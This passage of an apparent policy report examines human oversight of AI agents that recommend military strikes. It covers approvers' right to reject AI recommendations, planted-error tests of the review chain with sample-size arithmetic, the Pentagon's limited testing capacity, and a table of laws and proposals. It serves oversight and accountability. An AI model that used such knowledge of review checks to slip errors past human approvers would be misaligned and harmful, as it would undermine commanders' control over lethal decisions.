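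**Refusal without penalty** protects an approver who has doubts but fears being blamed if they refuse and the target later kills someone. According to PolicyRisk's *HALO Act of 2026* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require systems to let commanders reject or challenge AI recommendations. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* adds that the bill would protect whistleblowers. If approvers refused 5% of the 200 packages and each refusal led to 40 more minutes of drone time, the total would be nearly seven extra hours, and a few of those delays would let real launchers escape.

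A formal right to refuse may not change much if commanders still ask people to explain only their refusals. Reviewers could examine a random sample of approvals just as closely, so that people know they may have to explain those too.

**Tests of the whole human-machine chain** are meant to find failures that appear only when people and software work together. Testers could extend the planted-error test already proposed for target folders through to the approved strike. If reviewers stopped all 300 planted errors, the testers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such errors get through. To keep reviewers from expecting an error in every folder, the testers might mix in 2,700 correct ones. Reviewing all 3,000 folders at 30 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, or 15 ten-hour days for all ten approvers.

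With a new model every 30 days, those approvers would spend half their time on tests. A test with 60 errors planted among 600 folders would take each approver three days, but even a perfect result would show only that fewer than 5% of errors get through. The Pentagon would have to accept slower model changes, hire more testers or settle for less certainty. For agents that help build target packages, slower changes seem the best choice.

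### Who would do the testing?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's responsible-AI work on 14 October. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and that officials didn't expect to fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan. A council meant to share advice between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

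The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their requirements didn't align with the department's guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage. The division gives guidance and isn't the Pentagon's main testing body, so its vacancies are only indirect evidence of how much testing the military can do.

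The testing budget is a more direct concern. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds. Yet the Senate text would have that office check that autonomous systems work against realistic enemies. Another Senate provision would create a command for autonomous systems with its own operational testing authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That could add testers who know the equipment, but the command would also be under pressure to field it.

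NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it. It also gave agencies until early October to submit standard testing methods for review, but they have to publish them only "where appropriate". No one has published how many people can test targeting agents or how long one evaluation takes.

### Law, policy and proposals

No law specifically requires any of the six engineering safeguards for an agent that only recommends strikes. An administration can require them through policy sooner than Congress can through legislation, but a later administration can also withdraw the requirement quickly. NSPM-11 itself cancelled an earlier presidential memorandum on national-security AI.

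| Status in late November 2026 | Measure | Does it reach an agent that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Distinction, proportionality and precaution | Yes, through the people who plan and decide |
| Law, apparently in the fiscal 2026 defence act | Notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 | Only if the directive does |
| Policy | Directive 3000.09 | Apparently not, unless the agent is part of a weapon |
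| Policy | The 2020 AI principles and NSPM-11's demand for tested, controllable AI | Yes, in general terms |
| Proposal | Senate text of the fiscal 2027 defence act | Possibly, depending on the final definitions |
| Proposal | Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Probably |
| Proposal | AI Guardrails Act's limits on autonomous force | Probably not, if a commander approves each strike |
| Proposal | A treaty on autonomous weapons | Probably not, on the 2025 wording |
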